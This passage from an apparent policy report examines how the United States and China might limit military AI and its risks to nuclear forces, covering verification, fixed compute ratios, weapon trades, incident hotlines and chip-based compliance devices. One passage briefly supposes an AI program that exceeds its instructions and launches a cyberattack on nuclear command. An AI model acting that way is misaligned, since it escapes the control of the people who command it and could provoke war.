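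The comparison has a serious weakness, because a state can do without enriched uranium more easily than without computing. A limit on large training runs would affect medical research and office software as much as missile tracking. Coe and Vaynman discuss the same difficulty for the period between the world wars. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors would not have had to tell civilian from military ones, but this would have done too much damage to their economies. A less drastic limit on computing might do less economic harm, but it would also allow more military use.

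Satellite estimates are also too rough to verify a precise limit. If a treaty capped each site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, Cottier and Bye's estimate for the Huawei site, which ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, could not show whether China was complying. Such estimates would be much more useful for detecting a site ten times the limit. Better algorithms, and training spread over several sites, would weaken both sabotage as a deterrent and a limit on the size of data centres.

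Monitoring devices attached to the chips might give more precise figures, though the state being monitored would have to trust that they reported nothing else. A neutral organization could also inspect and report only whether a state had complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both states would have to believe that the organization was competent, impartial and free of spies, and Iraq's experience with United Nations inspectors gives them reason to doubt that.

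AI could itself improve monitoring, for example by finding new construction in satellite pictures. This would help states reach agreements without inspections. But for an agreement on missiles, software that can count every mobile launcher can also help target them, so the weaker state might prefer that its rival count them less accurately.

### Rules about conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states may do better to restrict what rivals do than what rivals have. The 1925 Geneva Protocol took this approach. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which soldiers would notice, but did not restrict laboratories or factories. Such a rule needs less inspection because violations have visible effects.

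Some promises about conduct are easier to verify than others. If two states promise not to destroy each other's early-warning satellites, the owner of a satellite will usually know within minutes that it has stopped working, although not always why. A promise not to break into nuclear command networks is harder to verify, because a skilled intruder may leave no trace. Nobody outside the command system could see whether a state was honoring a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Verifying that would require access to some of the most secret software a nuclear-armed state has.

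States can also detect a violation of a rule about conduct only after it has happened. A state can respond to the loss of one satellite or to a single intrusion, and the prospect of that response may deter further attacks. The same rule would give much less protection against an attack that destroyed most of a state's nuclear forces, because the victim might have little left to respond with.

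## What unequal states can agree to

Even if two unequal states could verify an agreement, both would have to prefer it to having none. The state that leads in AI does not want to give up its lead, and the other does not want to commit to staying behind. Each may also expect better terms later.

### Why both sides wait

Suppose the United States and China tried to fix a permanent split of their combined AI compute. Rhodium's projections for 2030 range from 3 to 1 in America's favour to 17 to 1. If Washington expects 17 to 1, it expects about 94 per cent of the total without an agreement. If Beijing expects 3 to 1, it expects 25 per cent. These shares add up to 119 per cent, so no split can give both sides what they expect without an agreement. They would agree only if ending the race was worth at least as much to them as the 19 percentage points they would together give up.

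*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil 2019) explains why leading states tend to overestimate the benefits of waiting. A leading state keeps its research secret so that rivals cannot copy it. Its rivals do the same, so it does not know how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the state is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Canfil calls this the "opacity trap" in a 2026 article.

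Suppose a lead is worth 2 a year to the leader, and that once the rival catches up, the leader loses 1 a year for ten years to an arms race. An agreement now would prevent both the gain and the loss. Waiting is worth 16 − 10 = 6 if the rival is eight years behind, but 4 − 10 = −6 if it is only two years behind. The leader should wait only if its lead will last more than five years, but the rival's secrecy prevents it from knowing whether it will. Canfil concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short.

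The missile with several warheads is a good Cold War example. The United States deployed the first one in 1970 and did not give it up in the arms talks of the time. The Soviet Union followed within about five years, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. American planners then began to fear for their own silos. Secrecy only partly explains this mistake, since American critics had predicted that the Soviet Union would copy the weapon.

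Canfil's argument fits some parts of AI better than others. Anyone can test a published Chinese model and find that it is about three months behind, so Washington has good evidence that its lead in models is short. Its lead in chips looks longer. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits on compute. The trap is most likely in secret military uses, where neither government can see how far the other has got.

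### China's refusal to accept limits

China has consistently refused to negotiate reductions with the United States and Russia while its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. A foreign ministry spokesman called the idea "unreasonable and unrealistic", according to the Washington Examiner's *China dismisses Trump hopes of trilateral denuclearization talks with Russia*. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China justifies its separate position by citing the "vast differences" between nuclear-armed states' forces and policies, as UTS (2025), an Australian university, explains.

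Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, traces this attitude to the history of nuclear test bans. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China into a partial test ban before China had tested a bomb. China signed the full ban in 1996, after 45 tests. The United States had carried out 1,050 by then. To Beijing, the superpowers seemed to ban each activity once they had done enough of it. A freeze on compute at today's ratio of about seven to one would look much the same.

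In *Keeping Pace with the Times*, Wu (2025) distinguishes limits on weapons, which he says are widely seen as unrealistic for now, from measures to reduce risk, such as giving notice of missile launches. China has been reluctant to adopt even these measures, although they would not restrict its arsenal. Wu attributes this to China's practice of putting a reliable force ahead of reassuring others and protecting that force with secrecy. He argues that the growth of China's arsenal is putting this tradition under strain. The Soviet Union had reason to cooperate because both superpowers feared a surprise attack and could gain from removing that fear.

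Wu thinks China should change its view of arms control, and that the United States could help by limiting its missile defences and offensive forces and by accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other. Pressure has not worked; in 2020 the first Trump administration tried and failed to shame China into negotiating. But Wu's advice would require the United States to act first, and he predicts that China would cooperate later without any promise from China that it would. Restraint in AI would also be less convincing than restraint in missile defence, because China can count interceptors but cannot see whether the United States has stopped using software to search for Chinese missiles.

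China's position shows faint signs of becoming more flexible. It has traditionally insisted on deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate, but Xi Jinping did not repeat this demand in his statement for the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. On the same day, President Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. That would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700, still 2.7 times China's 620. Trump called it "a hard thing" to do. One reason it would be hard is that Russia has 4,400 weapons.

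### Fixed ratios

States of unequal strength have sometimes accepted unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total weight of battleships and similar large warships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total, not 60. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender's. By that measure, the American fleet would be too weak to attack if Japan had 70 per cent, since it would be only 1.43 times as strong (1 / 0.7), but strong enough if Japan had 60 per cent, when it would be 1.67 times as strong.

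Japan accepted the lower figure partly because the treaty also stopped the United States and Britain from fortifying new bases in much of the western Pacific, so an American fleet attacking Japan would have had to fight a long way from its repair docks. Japan also knew that the United States could afford to build far more ships, so the ratio would probably have been worse without a treaty. American codebreakers could read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so the United States knew that Japan would settle for 60 per cent. A state with better AI might have the same advantage in a future negotiation, which gives the weaker side another reason not to negotiate.

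The battleship limits held for well over a decade. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers and not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation, and their influence grew. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later.

This kind of limit would be easier to apply to nuclear warheads than to AI. If the United States and Russia returned to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, a 5:5:3 ratio would allow China 930. China is thought to have deployed only 34, so it could keep adding warheads for years under the treaty. But the treaty would also make China's lower rank official, which may matter as much to Beijing as the number.

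A 5:3 ratio in compute would be a much larger change. With the American and Chinese shares at 72 and 10 per cent, China would have to more than quadruple its compute while the United States added none, or the United States would have to give up about 77 per cent of its own. Neither could happen quickly. A ratio closer to the present one would be easier for Washington to accept, but it would offer China little except protection from falling further behind. Negotiators would also have to revise any ceiling often, because chips don't keep much of their value for a decade or more, as battleships did, and a better algorithm can increase what the same chips can do.

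### Trades between different weapons

Two states can avoid arguing over which is ahead if each gives up something different. *Mapping the Influence* (2024), by the British think tank BASIC, predicts that future agreements between the major powers will be asymmetric and span different weapon systems. It adds that workable agreements are hard to identify because so many states and weapons are involved.

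The first limits on long-range missiles contained a trade of this kind. In 1972 the United States let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles while it had 1,054. It could accept this because it had more bombers and was ahead in putting several warheads on one missile. The two countries also agreed to restrict missile defences, which gave each less reason to build more missiles. But unequal limits can be hard to defend at home even when they make military sense. These were unpopular in Washington, and Congress asked for equal limits in future treaties.

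At Reykjavik in 1986, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept its research on space-based missile defence inside the laboratory. President Reagan refused. Nobody knew whether the defence would ever work, but the chance that it might was enough to make the Soviet Union fear it and the United States unwilling to bargain it away. The following year the Soviet Union stopped making an agreement on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to missile defence, and the two countries agreed to ban those missiles separately.

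AI is now in a similar position, so a trade would be easier if it limited the hardware that makes AI dangerous to nuclear forces rather than AI itself. The United States might limit its interceptors in orbit in exchange for China limiting the number of missiles in its silos. China would be trading a future threat for a present one. Each country could verify the other's limits with its own satellites.

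The difficult part is choosing the number of interceptors. Lair and colleagues estimate that a defence against four North Korean missiles needs about 5,600. Each missile launched from China's silo field at Hami would require 248 interceptors, so the same system could engage about 23 of them launched together. That would be little use against a full attack, but more than enough for the 11 or so missiles left after an American strike that destroyed 90% of the silos. A shield large enough to stop a North Korean attack would therefore still worry China. To reassure China, the United States would have to settle for a smaller shield and either find another defence against North Korea, such as interceptors based near it, or accept the risk.

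States can also trade weapons for political concessions. China broke off nuclear talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In May 2026 Trump was holding back a sale to Taiwan worth $12 billion to $14 billion and called it "a very good negotiating chip", as Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. China insists that nuclear issues should not be separated from the wider relationship, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* Linking the issues gives the two governments more to bargain with, but a dispute over Taiwan can then end talks about nuclear accidents.

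### Rules on conduct

States can agree on rules about behaviour without settling which of them is stronger. In 1972, after years of collisions and near misses, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships or manoeuvre dangerously near them. Neither navy wanted a young officer's stunt to start a war, and each could keep whatever ships it had. Captains could see violations happen, and officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

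India and Pakistan have kept a similar rule despite their inequality and several military crises. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of them every January. The agreement covers sites such as reactors and enrichment plants but not missile bases, and India struck bases with suspected nuclear missions in May 2025 without breaking it. The rule has survived partly because neither side has much military reason to attack the sites it protects, and because an attack on them could spread radiation across the border.

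The stronger side gives up little by accepting these rules. It would give up much more under a ban on hacking nuclear command networks, because the state that is best at hacking would lose the most. The weaker state would gain a good deal, but it would have to trust the stronger one to give up an advantage in the middle of a war, when the advantage is worth most, and the naval agreement was never tested in that way.

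A less demanding precedent is a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. This promise forbids nothing, but it gives the victim a reason to ask before acting, which would be useful whether a person or an AI program had caused the interference.

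### What governments have said so far

Governments have made several statements about AI and nuclear weapons, but none limits the AI that could help find missiles or break into networks.

| Date | Statement | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, intelligence, targeting and cyberattacks |
| December 2025 | The UN General Assembly calls for human control and oversight where nuclear command systems use AI | Sensors and conventional weapons outside those systems; not binding |
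| September 2026 | China and the United States agree on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Any limit on either country's AI |
| 19 November 2026 | China, Russia and the United States promise a dialogue on nuclear risks | Timetable and specific steps |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that people must be involved in major military operations | A definition of "major" or "involved" |

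The 2024 statement affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither country seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision, so both could agree easily, and the statement did little to change what either was doing. It is mainly useful as a starting point, because others can ask a government that has accepted the principle what it means for a warning system.

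The General Assembly's resolution goes further, because it covers command, control and communications as a whole. More than 110 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and over 40 abstained. But the opponents included the United States and Russia, which have most of the world's nuclear weapons. A large majority of states without such weapons can show that a norm is popular, but they cannot bind the nuclear-armed states that would have to follow it.

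In September 2026 the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The Chinese text was almost identical but used the term "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) from ChinaTechNews. The next exchange was due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese account of the summit added that AI "must be kept under human control". In its 2025 white paper, China had already said that military AI must be under human control "at all times", as the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes.

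In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that these steps are confidence-building measures rather than arms control, since they include no verification or enforcement and leave the balance of AI power unchanged. Such measures are voluntary, make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. These steps were probably possible because they let the United States keep its lead without requiring China to promise to stay behind.

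Bessent's account of the November meeting is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones. It is also weaker evidence of an agreement, because it comes from a television interview with one side and because human involvement could mean only that an officer approves a list of a thousand targets. Bessent told the same interviewer that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and saw no conflict between the two aims.

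The three presidents' statement that week repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. All five nuclear powers recognized by the NPT had endorsed that line in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the new declaration, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister said officials would keep in touch at working level. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball as saying the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks.

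Talks among the five powers have produced even less. In April 2026 an American official said the United States had given the other four detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm to Davenport that a written proposal existed.

### Which proposals could work

Rival states are more likely to agree to a proposal if they can check each other's compliance, if the weaker side gains from it, and if it would still suit both sides after the AI gap between them changed. The table applies these tests to the main proposals.

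| Proposal | Can a rival check it? | Does the weaker side gain? | Would it survive a changing gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe reviews | No, but it hardly needs to | Yes, its own forces become safer | Yes |
| Keeping AI apart from launch systems | Barely | Only if it can afford slower decisions | Probably |
| A channel for AI incidents | Yes, by using it | Yes, a little | Yes |
| No interference with nuclear command | Sometimes, after the event | Yes, a great deal | Doubtful |
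| Devices in chips that prove compliance | In principle | Only if it trusts the chips | Yes, if both can agree on new rules |
| Devices that keep compute in balance | In principle | Yes | That is their purpose, but the leader pays |

Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons together may be easier to reach than agreements on either subject alone, and in November 2026 it started a project to identify measures that Beijing and Washington might accept. It argues that the speed of change in AI does not rule out an agreement, because armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement made now would cover systems that will still be taking shape for years. It answers the objection that private companies' involvement makes any agreement less certain by arguing that AI testing standards are partly public because much of AI is commercial, so governments can refer to them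 without revealing secret programmes.

Both points are good for software built into a warning system or command post, but weaker for cyber tools, which armed forces can adopt much faster. This suggests that agreements should begin with nuclear forces' own systems, which change slowly, and leave cyber tools to rules on how states may use them.

#### Reviews that each state does alone

In a fail-safe review, a state looks for ways its own nuclear weapons could be used by mistake, without permission or because of a cyberattack. The US Congress ordered one in its defence legislation for 2022, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged other nuclear-armed states to do the same. Reviewers can check whether a program's training data included realistic false alarms, or what officers would do if two systems gave conflicting results.

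A state can review its own systems without trusting any other state. If Pakistan finds a flaw in its warning software, it benefits whatever India does, and India benefits too because it might otherwise be the victim of Pakistan's mistake. The gap in AI capabilities makes little difference, although a state with weaker experts will find fewer flaws. But a review cannot remove the reasons for a dangerous posture. A government that fears losing its missiles within minutes may learn how unreliable its warning system is and still decide to depend on it.

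#### A firebreak around the launch decision

Strategists have long called the line between conventional and nuclear war a "firebreak". A state could build a similar gap into its software, for example by physically separating launch systems from AI that gives warnings or advice, as Sethi suggests. People would have to carry information across the gap, so a faulty program could not pass an error straight to the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues more generally that human control is meaningful only with operational safeguards.

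Rivals could hardly inspect the gap without seeing some of a state's most secret systems, but they could exchange written descriptions of their rules, which would at least reveal disagreements. In a related proposal, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China do not use the same phrase to justify different amounts of automation, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

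A firebreak also takes time. The United States can wait a few extra minutes because its submarines would survive an attack, but a state that plans to launch on warning may feel that it cannot. The countries that most need the safeguard are therefore the least likely to want it, unless their forces also become harder to destroy.

#### An incident channel

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Officials could use the hotline to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

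However, an attacker would make the same call to gain time. Suppose that half of all incidents are accidents, and that a government always calls after an accident and calls after four attacks in five. A call then raises the chance that an incident was an accident only from 50 to 56 per cent. If the caller also sends records of what its program did, which an attacker would provide in, say, one case in ten, the chance rises to 91 per cent. The two countries would need to decide in advance which records to share, because nobody will settle that during a crisis.

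A hotline also works only if China's government answers it. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore puts more emphasis on the habit of talking than on the hotline itself. Regular exchanges about minor faults would give junior officials a routine they could follow without asking permission.

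#### Leaving nuclear command alone

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Jiang wants to ban autonomous attacks on nuclear command. Their proposals came from a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Both rules would help against a program that exceeds its instructions, but they would not stop a president from ordering the attack. In the war game on cyberattacks, human players on most teams that had a way into the enemy's nuclear network chose to use it, so deliberate attacks are a danger as well as accidents.

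A complete ban on interference would deal with this, but it is unclear which systems it would protect. If each country listed its nuclear networks, as India and Pakistan list their reactors, an attacker could use the list as a guide. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that this is true of monitoring in general, since information that builds trust can also be exploited. If the countries did not list their networks, an intruder could claim not to have known that a network was protected. A state might also route its conventional military messages through protected networks to keep them safe in a war, and its enemy would then feel cheated.

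Early-warning satellites would be a better place to start, because there are few of them and a violation is easier to notice. A promise not to attack them would benefit China more with each satellite it adds, and would protect the United States against the sequence of misunderstandings that Acton describes. But the promise would be hard to keep in a conventional war if those satellites were guiding missile defences.

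#### Guarantees built into chips

Hardware-enabled guarantees are devices in AI chips that enforce certain rules or prove to outsiders that the chips follow them. Researchers including James Petrie and Onni Aarne have proposed a flexible kind whose rules governments could update. A small secure processor would sit beside the main one in a casing designed to resist tampering. The secure processor would check what the chip was doing and either report compliance or block a forbidden operation. The report could leave out everything else, so it would reveal much less than an inspector's visit.

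This device might become the equivalent of the sensor that American inspectors planned to use at the Soviet missile factory, but it could help check only rules about the amount of computing, not its purpose. Older chips would also lack it. If world compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had the device, those older chips would make up 30 per cent of the total after one year and 9 per cent after two. That is fairly quick, but designing the device would take years first, and both countries' factories would have to adopt it.

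Trust is the larger obstacle. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door. A government that suspects an ordinary American chip will not readily accept one with a component that can switch it off. Joint design and the right to take apart randomly chosen chips would help, but China might still prefer devices that only report what a chip is doing, rather than devices that can block it.

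In the "balance of power" version, the devices would also stop any country from using far more compute than its rivals. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025 and the United States about 14 million. A limit of five to one would have allowed the United States to use 10 million. The other 4 million, nearly three times the capacity of Colossus 2, would have stood idle or been restricted to approved purposes. China would clearly gain, but the United States would accept such a limit only if it feared a race, or a loss of control over AI, more than it valued its lead.

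Under a ratio of this kind, China could hold America back by building less. Negotiators could avoid this by letting both ceilings rise on a fixed schedule, but then the ratio would depend on their guesses about the future. Equal compute would not guarantee equal capabilities, since one side might have better algorithms. A deal between the two leaders in AI would also leave out Russia, which has little compute to limit but more warheads than any other country, and so would probably ask for a trade rather than a ratio.
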